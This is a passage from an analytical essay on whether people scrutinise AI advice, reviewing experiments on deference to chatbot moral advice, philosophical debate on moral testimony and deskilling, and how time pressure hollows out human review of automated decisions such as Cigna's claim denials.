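So whether a later deadline would help depends on what is stopping him from checking. If he wants to check and knows what to look for, more time may be all he needs. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, many people accepted wrong answers even though they had unlimited time and could have tested them with simple arithmetic, which suggests that they lacked either the desire to check or the knowledge of how to. In Johnson's experiment, people who made more effort weren't more accurate, possibly because they couldn't tell which details counted against the AI.

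Recognising the evidence depends partly on the person. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of experience gave less weight to the AI. But an expert who does this will also miss out on some of the AI's good advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were less likely to follow wrong answers if they did better on a short reasoning test, and more likely to if they trusted AI more.

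We can learn little about leisure from these experiments, because none of them interrupted people or gave them something else to worry about. A person with a ten-second countdown can still give the task full attention, while the man with the toddler has an hour but keeps losing his place. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much he would struggle. He might follow wrong advice no more often than the people with a countdown, or he might never begin to doubt it.

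They also tested people on wrong answers, which participants could see on the screen, and not on omissions. If the shopper's advisor has left out the housing order, she could spend an extra ten minutes opening every link in its answer and still not learn that the hens were indoors.

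## Do people weigh the reasons given with moral advice?

People can check part of the moral advice they receive without opening a source, by asking whether the reasons support the recommendation. If a chatbot tells the shopper to buy barn eggs because hens are healthier indoors, she can ask whether health is what she cares about. To test whether people do this, researchers have changed the reasons and checked whether the advice lost influence. If people weigh reasons, a recommendation with good reasons should persuade more of them than the same recommendation alone.

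### A trolley dilemma with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Before judging whether it was right to push him, 1,269 people read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice was either for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022. The researchers made the versions without an argument by deleting the sentences that supported the recommendation.

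The table gives the share of people who thought it was right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The recommendation made a large difference, but adding an argument had no detectable effect. The largest gap, 70% versus 77%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and it runs in the opposite direction from what we would expect if arguments persuaded people. People did notice the arguments, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29).

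Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant, so people accept any advice as an easy way out and justify it to themselves afterwards. Their evidence is that, among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible (4.31) than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor (3.79). They also rated ChatGPT as having less moral authority. The researchers think people made up for the low authority by persuading themselves that the advice was plausible.

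Another possible explanation is that people who think ChatGPT has little authority follow its advice only if they already find it plausible. Because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, this would produce the same pattern without any justification after the fact.

The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemma without advice, so it doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people. And someone who reads only the recommendation can still think of the main argument for pushing, that five lives are more than one, from the dilemma itself. The deleted sentences may therefore have told people little they didn't know, in which case equal influence doesn't mean that people ignored reasons.

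### The uncle and the laptop

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked about conflicts that someone might really take to a chatbot. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. They marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). A ChatGPT model had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice.

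Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 compared with 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. The philosopher's advice was not detectably more persuasive, but this doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive. Based on the reported figures, the difference in influence was about 2 points, with a margin of roughly 11 points either way. That margin is nearly as large as the whole effect of the advice.

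The second study gave people direct experience of the advisor. 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When someone complained that colleagues were taking credit for their work, the useful version suggested meeting privately with the manager and giving specific examples. The useless version answered a similar question by recommending daily interpretive dance and at least three potted plants. Participants then judged their dilemma again with advice that seemed to come from AdviceAI but was the same ready-made text whichever version they had used.

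Participants could tell the versions apart. After asking two questions of their own, they rated the useful version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50. They also said they would be less willing to follow the useless version. Yet the useless version's poor record didn't detectably weaken its influence. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people about 24 points apart when it came from the useful version and 29 points apart when it came from the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had picked these two dilemmas because advice about them had influenced people in the first study, so advice on other questions may have less effect.

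Ignoring an advisor's record could be reasonable if people judge advice by its reasons, since a good reason is still good when it comes from a chatbot that recommended potted plants. But people may instead accept any recommendation that looks sensible.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in a third study, with 663 people. Everyone used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice about the dilemma. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read only the recommendation, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text about as long. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

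In the groups given good reasons or no reasons, taken together, the average judgment moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option, from 25.3 to 16.9. Good reasons did not have a significantly greater effect than no reasons. The recommendation alone moved judgments by 6.9 points, and the groups were about equal in size, so the recommendation with good reasons must have moved them by roughly 10. Good reasons may therefore still have a small additional effect.

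Advice with absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the agreement with the uncle. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. The finding that this advice failed to persuade people is more secure.

The researchers conclude that people defer to moral advice one answer at a time, using a rule of thumb that it "seems good enough". They look for signs that something is wrong and accept the recommendation if they see none. This undemanding check catches a claim that a laptop is sentient, but it can miss an unfounded reason that looks sensible. For example, the supposedly good advice about the laptop included the claim that the uncle would probably understand the decision as a smart financial move, although AdviceAI had no information about how he would react.

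It is less certain that people were deferring, because a reason may still have convinced them. The neutral restatement repeated both prices, so people given no reasons still saw the main argument for selling online. Perhaps the recommendation led them to give the extra $100 more weight. Reasons might matter more when people couldn't have thought of them on their own, as with the housing order in the shopper's case.

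### When advisors disagree

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff (2026) compared AI and human advice in four studies with a wider range of dilemmas. The first used nine sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people means harming others. Deontological advice, which appealed to duties or to rules such as the one against killing, reliably led more people to choose the deontological option. Utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall, had little effect.

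That is hard to reconcile with the trolley experiment, where about three quarters of the people advised to push the stranger agreed, although most people normally say he shouldn't be pushed. Wolff used more dilemmas, of varying difficulty, so the bridge dilemma may be one in which utilitarian advice is unusually persuasive. Krügel and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found a surprisingly strong influence there.

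In Wolff's second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice affected people's decisions. The overall strength of the effect varied with how close the people in the dilemma were to each other, but AI advice remained about as persuasive as human advice.

In the third study, people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, most people followed them. When they disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful they found it, not by which advisor had given it. People can't fully follow both sides of conflicting advice, so they have to choose, and this may be when they look hardest at the content. But they may rate advice as more helpful because they have already chosen it, so the ratings don't prove that they weighed the reasons first.

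In the fourth study, people decided before they saw any advice. Many still changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially in everyday dilemmas and in sacrificial dilemmas where their first choice had been utilitarian. AI and human advice again had similar effects. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice mainly to save effort, whether it comes from an AI or a human.

### Distrusting an advisor and following its advice

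People's stated opinions of artificial moral advisors are less favourable. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first two (1,008 and 1,030 participants), people judged a dilemma and then read a recommendation from either a human or an AI advisor. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding with it.

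People trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following it. These differences were not large, with standardised effects in the second study of 0.29 for both trust and willingness, which is small to medium, and 0.11 for blame. Even when people agreed with the AI, they were less inclined to expect that they would agree with its next piece of advice than with the human's.

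People were also more wary of advisors, human or artificial, who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning.

Another of the four studies gives more direct evidence on whether people can spot irrelevant considerations. Myers and Everett showed 377 people how four advisors responded to three versions of a dilemma about killing one employee to save the others. One advisor changed its recommendation when the person making the decision was a woman instead of a man, but not when the number of people saved rose from 5 to about 1,000. People trusted this advisor least. The researchers showed all its answers together, so people could see that it had responded to the wrong fact, whereas a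 chatbot user normally sees one answer to one version of the question.

Myers and Everett didn't ask people to judge the dilemmas again after reading the advice, so their studies measured opinions of the advisors, not the influence of the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study that measured both among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more, but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological.

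People can distrust AI advice and still be influenced by it, partly because trusting it less than a human's advice may still mean trusting it quite a lot. In the first laptop study, people rated ChatGPT about 11% less reliable than the philosopher. If its influence had been lower by the same proportion, its advice would have moved people by 11 or 12 points instead of 13, a difference too small to detect with 189 participants. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people rated the useless version of AdviceAI far worse than the useful one, and it was no less persuasive.

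Rating an advisor also differs from judging a dilemma, because people rate what the advisor is like in general but judge the dilemma with a particular recommendation in front of them. You can distrust a shoe salesman and still accept his point that the shoes are too small. And people who find a dilemma difficult may welcome a suggestion from an advisor they don't think much of.

### Choosing an advisor by its reasons

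In most of these experiments, people saw one piece of advice at a time, but Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, let participants compare replies from three AI advisors. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and the UK, then showed them the advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows the replies for a participant who values caring for others above achievement, and how often people chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

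| What the advisor shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | Caring for her also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that starts from what they care about. If so, people don't just want an advisor to agree with them.

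However, the "opposite" decision was only the opposite of the one the questionnaire implied. Participants never said what they would do themselves, so some may have chosen this advisor because they agreed with its recommendation. The clearest test of reasons compares the two advisors that recommended the same decision. Sharing the user's values made no detectable difference there (31% compared with 29%), which fits the results of the trolley and laptop experiments.

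Park and colleagues then asked which advisor, if any, participants would use for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close to them, dividing a charitable donation or screening job applicants. This time participants couldn't see the advisors' replies before choosing. They refused all three advisors in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are the easiest to compare because they cover the same six situations. Participants no longer preferred the advisor that shared only their values.

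People with a stronger preference for one value over another were more likely to refuse even a consultation. The third of people with the weakest preferences refused in 5% of cases, and the third with the strongest refused in 17%. Perhaps those with stronger preferences felt less need for help, but the study doesn't show why they refused more often.

People have good reason to be more careful about letting an AI act than about asking its opinion, because they can still reject an opinion. But the other experiments suggest that an opinion often changes the decision, so consulting an advisor may give it more influence than people expect.

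These choices were hypothetical, and they show which advisors people prefer, not whether people check the advice. Someone could choose an advisor because it shares her values and then accept its recommendations without examining them. The shared values might even make her less likely to examine them.

### Would people notice a missing consideration?

The selfish advice about the laptop mentioned the extra $100, what the money could pay for and how the uncle might react, but not that the seller had already agreed to sell him the laptop. Participants knew about the agreement because the dilemma had just described it. The researchers didn't test whether participants noticed the omission.

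The shopper has no such description to compare with her advisor's answer. To find out whether people notice this kind of omission, researchers would have to leave a relevant fact out of both the dilemma and the advice, and give participants a way to discover it. The missing fact could be that the uncle had already given away his old computer because he was counting on the deal. Participants could ask AdviceAI further questions or read the uncle's messages, and the researchers could count how many found out before deciding.

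None of these studies tested how people search for a missing consideration, or whether more time would help them find it. Researchers could test the effect of time by giving some participants two minutes and others twenty, or by interrupting half of them.

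## Is it acceptable to follow moral advice without checking it?

Someone who follows moral advice without examining it may still do the right thing, but philosophers disagree about whether that is good enough. They use the term "moral testimony" for telling someone that an act is right or wrong. *A plea for moral deference* notes that critics have called reliance on it "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Most of the debate concerns advice from other people, but it also matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for moral advice and has no time to check it.

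In an invented case, Ruth's brother is unconscious after a stroke, and she has the legal authority to decide about his treatment. An operation would probably save his life, but he would probably need help with eating, washing and dressing from then on. Without the operation, he will probably die within days. Years ago he told Ruth he would never want to depend on other people like that. The surgeon needs an answer by midnight. Ruth asks an AI advisor, which tells her she ought to refuse the operation.

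Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains that the dispute is about "pure" moral testimony, which comes without reasons. If Ruth believes she ought to refuse only because the advisor said so, she is deferring. Nobody objects if she trusts others about non-moral matters, such as her brother's chance of survival, or if she listens to moral advice and assesses it critically.

### Why a good person might want to understand

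Hills argues against deference roughly as follows:

1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, the person has to grasp them.
3. Pure testimony tells her what is right but not why.
4. So a person who acts only on pure testimony may do the right thing, but her action has no moral worth.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives the correct change only because another person told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right.

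Hills uses "grasping the reasons" to mean having a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why it is right, give one in her own words, and work out from the reasons that the act is right. She can do the same in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, so an adviser usually can't pass them on just by stating a conclusion.

Understanding the reason for the advice could make a difference to Ruth that same night. Suppose a new scan at eleven o'clock shows less damage than the surgeon feared, and her brother might eventually live on his own. If Ruth understood that she should refuse because he didn't want to depend on others, she could see that this reason is now much weaker. With only the advisor's verdict, she would have to ask again, and she might not realise that she needed to.

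Howell, whose view Hills discusses, thinks deference is bad for a person's character. Ruth might know from testimony that refusing is right and still feel that she is abandoning her brother, because her feelings and other beliefs don't yet fit that judgment. Hills replies that a judgment Ruth reached by intuition could be just as isolated from her feelings and other beliefs. Trusting a reliable adviser could also be a first step, with the feelings following later.

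Hills concludes that deferring on moral questions is less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares this to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but people who would fail to stop at one should not try. Similarly, some people with poor moral understanding would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

### Why relying on someone else might be responsible

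Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, starts from ordinary requests for advice. A journalist is about to travel to a conflict zone and wonders whether it would be a lie to avoid her family's questions about the trip. She can't decide, so she asks a friend whose judgment she trusts. Sliwa's argument is this:

1. People often have good reasons to take a friend's moral advice, and there is nothing wrong with doing so.
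2. Taking moral advice often means believing something because the friend said it.
3. So there is nothing wrong in general with believing a moral claim because someone else said it.

One good reason to rely on moral advice is bias. People who know they are biased may not know by how much, and they can overcorrect. Another reason is that some people are better at telling certain cases apart. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which takes practice. A doctor who is short of sleep, or whose patient is a friend, does well to ask a colleague about a scan, and Sliwa sees no relevant difference when the question is moral.

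Ruth has been awake for two days. She dreads losing her brother, which inclines her to consent. She would also have to look after him if he survived, which might incline her to refuse. She can't tell how much either is affecting her. On Sliwa's view, it would be responsible for her to rely on someone who doesn't share these interests.

The second step of the argument is the easiest to question. Friends usually give reasons, and someone who weighs them isn't deferring. In reply, Sliwa gives the example of Anna, who can't always tell whether her emails are rude. When a friend tells her that one is, Anna believes it, even if she had thought the email was fine.

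But Anna already knows that she shouldn't be rude and only needs help applying the rule. Ruth has to decide whether her brother's old wish matters more than the chance to save his life, which is harder to take on trust. Sliwa anticipates this worry and doubts that anyone can clearly separate learning to apply a norm from accepting one.

Sliwa also offers an explanation of why some cases of deference seem so disturbing. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save the child. According to Sliwa, this troubles us because Sam didn't already know the answer. Since he didn't, she thinks he was right to listen to his friend.

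### What Ruth should do tonight

Hills and Sliwa could probably agree about what Ruth should do. Hills allows that some people should do as a better judge tells them, and Ruth may be one of them at midnight, even if she wouldn't be after a week's rest. The two would still disagree about whether her decision lacks something. Markovits, another philosopher, argues against Hills that acting on testimony can have moral worth. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have a good reason to take it, even though you don't know how it works. Hills replies that this view makes it hard to say what the expert has that the person following her advice lacks.

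Moral worth mainly affects how much credit Ruth deserves, which matters less than her brother's treatment. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, similarly consider it a fault to care only about one's own moral understanding, because doing the right thing also matters. They think it can be wise to follow an expert when there is no time to consider the reasons, provided one has good grounds to trust the expert. Ruth can't postpone the decision, but she can try to understand the reasons next week.

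Besides, if Ruth decides alone, she might not understand her own judgment either, because she may go by a strong feeling that she can't explain. *AI Moral Enhancement*, by Volkman and Gabriels, describes experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people read about a brother and sister who had sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most condemned it, and many kept to that view after repeatedly failing to justify it.

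So a lot depends on whether she has good reasons to trust the adviser. Wiland points out in *Moral advice and joint agency* that advisers may have their own agenda, and that someone who doesn't know what to do will struggle to tell whose advice is worth trusting, especially when advisers disagree.

She doesn't need to be certain that the advisor is good. Suppose she would judge correctly 60% of the time in her present state. She thinks there is an even chance that the advisor is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, which is right 40% of the time. Its average is 65%, so she should follow it. If she thought there was only a one in three chance that it was good, the average would be about 57%, and she should rely on herself. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the question has a right answer.)

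Rodríguez-López and Rueda mention one way to find out, using the example of a hot-headed man who usually comes to share his friend's first reaction a couple of days later. This gives him good evidence that her moral judgment is better than his own in the heat of the moment. Ruth could test an AI advisor in the same way on decisions she has since had time to think about, but she would have to do it before the emergency. The test also wouldn't reveal facts that both she and the advisor had missed.

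### Deferring about facts and about what matters

Hills's argument applies only when the shopper defers to an advisor about what matters, for example by accepting that the hens' suffering matters more than saving 60p on a box. It doesn't apply when she takes the advisor's word for a fact, such as that the hens are indoors.

It isn't always obvious which kind of advice someone wants. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple ask a friend whether it would be okay to ask the wealthier set of parents to contribute more to their wedding. The couple may only want to know whether the parents would be upset, which is a factual question. Or they may know that the parents would happily pay and still wonder whether it's fair to ask.

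Choosing which facts to report involves both factual and moral judgment. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, discusses the philosopher Peter Singer's account, in which moral experts gather information, assess its relevance, combine it with a basic moral position and eliminate bias. Although the moral position comes third in this list, an advisor needs at least a rough one before it can assess what is relevant.

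Suppose Ruth's advisor finds two true pieces of information. One is an old message in which her brother said he would never want to depend on others. The other is a study of people with the disability he would face, most of whom said they were content with their lives. (The study is also invented.) The message matters more if the decision should follow what he wanted, and the study matters more if it should depend on how good his life would be for him. An advisor that reports only the message has pushed Ruth towards refusing without making a moral claim, and she could sincerely believe that she had trusted it only about the facts.

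So even if Ruth may trust the advisor about each fact, it doesn't follow that she may trust its choice of facts in the same way. The choice is less of a problem if the advisor bases it on her own values, as Giubilini and Savulescu intend. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that deference may be permissible when someone wants advice on how to act on values she shares with the advisor. But Ruth may never have considered whether her brother's past wishes matter more than his future contentment. Then the advisor has no view of hers to follow, and the facts it chooses to report will partly settle the question for her.

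The AI may also have a general leaning that she doesn't know about. Richter cites research in which newer versions of ChatGPT gave mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Such an AI might give the brother's contentment more weight than his wishes, or consider the burden of his care on other people.

Richter also distinguishes moral advisors from "epistemic" ones, such as systems that detect cancer, which developers can test against known cases. Someone testing Ruth's advisor could confirm that the message and the study are real, but whether she needed to hear about both is a moral question as well as a factual one.

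### Giving instructions or making people think

O'Neill and colleagues apply the worry about understanding to AI with the example of Flora, who is unsure what to eat after a lunch with friends. She visits her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked her some chicken. If Flora eats it only because an AI advisor recommended it, without seeing that she should be grateful for her grandmother's effort, then on some views she hasn't acted morally, even if eating it was right. She will also be no better at deciding next time.

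O'Neill and colleagues doubted that systems complex enough to give moral advice could supply adequate reasons for it. Chatbots now give reasons readily, but those reasons may leave out what influenced the answer. Such an omission is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot, but less of a problem for someone trying to understand the moral question.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) explain why in *Rage against the authority machines*, which distinguishes learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it's raining and she believes him, she defers. If he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, she learns by inspiration. Inspiration can work even when the speaker isn't serious. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper, and one day the joke makes her think back and find a real mistake.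 In the same way, a chatbot might remind Ruth of her brother's message, and she might see for herself why it matters. Her judgment would then no longer depend on the chatbot's reliability, even if the message had played no part in the chatbot's recommendation.

The paper *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential.

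Landes and colleagues conclude that developers should build "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds, and avoid "authority machines", which tell them what to do. But they acknowledge that people can learn from inspiration only as much as their patience, knowledge and abilities allow, and that thinking about moral problems is draining. With three hours left and no sleep, Ruth may get little from a machine that asks her good questions. If the machine also leaves out the study, she could reason well from her brother's message and still understand only half of the problem.

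### Would people lose their moral skills?

Landes and colleagues also worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. They cite research that links constant use of satellite navigation to poorer orientation. By analogy, people who let an advisor solve their moral problems would get less practice at noticing what matters and weighing it. They might behave well while they had the advisor, but without it they would be no better than before, and possibly worse.

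Losing the ability to read a map is acceptable if our phones do it well, but Landes and colleagues think that moral skills are different because they are valuable in themselves, as part of being human. People also need these skills to check advice. Someone who has stopped noticing moral considerations for herself is unlikely to notice which ones an advisor has omitted, however much time she has. Volkman and Gabriels fear that if this happened to everyone, nobody could correct the machines' mistakes.

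There is little direct evidence on whether relying on moral advice weakens people's own moral abilities. Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismiss the worry that advice would make people "moral cripples" because it is an empirical claim without data to support it. They add that people might instead learn from an expert, and Sliwa thinks that Anna could get better at recognising rudeness by relying on her friend. O'Neill and colleagues agree that this is an empirical question, but they think nobody should release such technology for moral decisions until there is good evidence that it doesn't weaken people's abilities.

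Even if deskilling is real, it is an objection only to habitual deference. Ruth won't lose her moral skills by deferring for one night, but she might if she asks a chatbot about every awkward conversation for ten years.

The same applies to an argument in Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022). She rejects the usual objections to moral deference, including the one based on understanding, but defends a moderate version of the view that something is wrong with it. As Landes and colleagues explain her position, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, and people who defer instead free-ride on others' judgment and leave mistaken authorities unchallenged. Her objection becomes more pressing if millions of people defer to the same few chatbots, because those people could all make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

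### Advisors that refuse to give a verdict

Several philosophers want AI to improve people's moral judgment without replacing it. Volkman and Gabriels propose AI mentors trained in different traditions, such as virtual versions of Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, which would argue with the user and with each other. They prefer these mentors to an oracle, whose answers they think nobody could confirm. They admit that this approach might make moral improvement harder, and regard making it harder as part of a philosopher's job.

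Rodríguez-López and Rueda are more optimistic about confirming answers because they think people who aren't moral experts can still recognise a good argument. They favour SocrAI, Lara and Deckers' proposed Socratic assistant, which would supply facts, clarify concepts and point out faults in reasoning. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think it could count as a moral expert because an expert's role is to explain the reasons for different courses of action.

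Rodríguez-López and Rueda accept that a person who has no time to consider the reasons for an urgent decision may be wise to follow a trusted expert. But SocrAI, the artificial expert they recommend, would give her only reasons to consider and wouldn't tell her what to do. They also say that uncritical deference even to the best AI system would be undesirable.

Ruth can't defer to SocrAI's verdicts if it doesn't give any, but its choice of facts might still influence her, and she could defer to that choice without realising it.

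Richter thinks that good moral judgment needs resistance, something that makes people question their first ideas, as a good friend or teacher does. Technology tends to remove resistance, and a chatbot that mostly agrees with its user removes a lot. But resistance takes time. Ruth and her brother would have benefited from a Socratic advisor or a set of arguing mentors last year, when they could have spent an evening discussing what he would want and why. Tonight she needs help with a decision, and these designs would give her more work.

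### Who is responsible if the advice is bad?

If a human adviser carelessly misleads Ruth, the adviser shares the blame. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why it is acceptable to defer to people. People may not be able to punish an AI system or hold it to account, so deferring to one could be different. Richter likewise argues that we shouldn't easily defer to AI on moral questions, because it cannot bear responsibility.

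The company behind the advisor may be responsible for a fault in its design, but Ruth can't ask the company tonight whether it stands by this particular recommendation. That gives her a reason to want better evidence that the advisor is reliable, but it doesn't show that she must never defer to it. If its advice were better than her own exhausted judgment, ignoring it just because nobody could be blamed for it wouldn't help her brother.

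Suppose Ruth refuses the operation and then learns that her brother's chance of living independently was 40%, not the 5% the advisor gave. Whether she needs an excuse depends on what she had reason to believe. Markovits argues that the right action for a person depends on her evidence. A doctor has good reasons to prescribe the medicine that the evidence favours, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. If Ruth had similarly strong evidence that the advisor was reliable, she may have decided well and been unlucky. But if she had opened the first app she found, she needs an excuse.

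Lack of time is only a partial excuse. It excuses her for skipping checks she couldn't have fitted in, such as a ten-hour search through medical journals, but not for failing to ask the surgeon whether the 5% was right, which would have taken a minute. If she was too distressed to think of the question, though, it would be harsh to blame her for not asking it, even though she had a minute to spare. The case for blaming her is stronger if she thought of the question and didn't bother to ask.

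How she came to be short of time also matters. If her brother had the stroke this afternoon, she couldn't have started earlier. But suppose the hospital told her on Monday that it would need a decision by Thursday night, and she avoided the subject all week because it upset her. On Thursday she has as little time as in the first case, but her lack of time is a weaker excuse because she could have foreseen and prevented it.

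People can be more or less responsible for being short of time. If Ruth spent the week looking after a sick child, few people would blame her, even though she did in a sense choose how to use her time. If she put off thinking because she expected a chatbot to answer in a minute, she has less of an excuse, especially as her brother bore the risk.

Even then, deferring to a reliable advisor on Thursday night could be her best option, though she may be to blame for leaving herself no time to think. If the hospital knew on Monday that it would need a decision but didn't tell her until Thursday evening, it bears much of the responsibility for her haste.

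## What happens to human review when there are many cases?

Many institutions rely on human review, in which a person must examine an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Ruth had one decision to make, but a reviewer for an insurer or a benefits office may have more than a hundred a day. The reviewer is paid to check, so she doesn't have to fit it around a toddler or a hospital visit, but her employer decides how much time she gets for each case.

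Suppose a benefits office receives 600 AI recommendations a day, and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The office has five reviewers who can each spend seven hours a day on this, which makes 35 hours, or 3.5 minutes per case. (All the figures about this office are invented.)

### Depth, coverage or speed

To give every case 10 minutes on the day it arrives, the office would need 15 reviewers. With five, it can give each case a shallower review of 3.5 minutes. It can also keep reviews at 10 minutes but cover only 210 cases a day, letting the other 390 recommendations take effect without review. Or it can give every case the full 10 minutes and let decisions run late. The backlog then grows by 390 cases a day, and after 20 working days 7,800 people are waiting for a decision.

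Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, which is 30 a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error. On the curve that Lijo uses for individual checks, a 3.5-minute review has a 50% chance of catching an error, so reviewing every case for 3.5 minutes catches about 15 errors a day. If the reviewers instead spend 10 minutes on each of 210 cases picked at random, they catch 86% of the errors in those cases, or about nine. Short reviews of every case catch more errors here because each extra minute spent on a case is less likely to reveal an error than the minute before.

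The result changes if the reviewer has to read the file before looking for errors. If reading takes three minutes, a 3.5-minute review leaves her 30 seconds to look, and the five reviewers catch about three errors a day. Ten-minute reviews of 210 cases catch about eight. Short reviews are then mostly a waste of time, even though a reviewer signs off on every case.

An office may choose between these options without saying so, simply because a manager sets a target of 120 cases per reviewer per day. The target can also affect what reviewers decide, because accepting a recommendation is often quicker than rejecting it. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to accept a recommendation and 12 minutes to reject one, since she has to write down her reasons for rejecting it. To finish 120 cases in a seven-hour day, she must average 3.5 minutes per case, so she can reject at most 15% of them. If the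 AI is wrong more often than that, she can't reject every wrong recommendation and still meet her target.

Some systems make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Privacy International (2024), in *Automating the hostile environment*, reported that UK immigration officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation from a Home Office tool, but not why they accepted one. Spatola argues that scarce time and productivity targets push officials from careful scrutiny towards routine acceptance. He thinks cognitive bias is only part of the explanation, because relying on the system can be a rational response to these working conditions.

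### Insurance claims reviewed in seconds

The best-known case of very short reviews comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the code for a test or treatment matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial. The software is much simpler than a chatbot, but the doctor is in the same position as the benefits reviewer.

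Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal Cigna documents for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. According to these documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, which is what the invented benefits office needs for one day's cases. At 10 minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours.

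A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed denials in batches of 50, which took about 10 seconds. If so, they probably opened hardly any of the files. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long.

A doctor doesn't need 10 minutes to see that two codes don't match, but the software has already made that comparison, and she adds nothing by only repeating it. To be useful, she would have to open the patient's notes and notice something the codes left out, such as a symptom that justified the test.

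Much of this remains an allegation. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients suing Cigna in California accuse it of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. It has also said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. A patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it.

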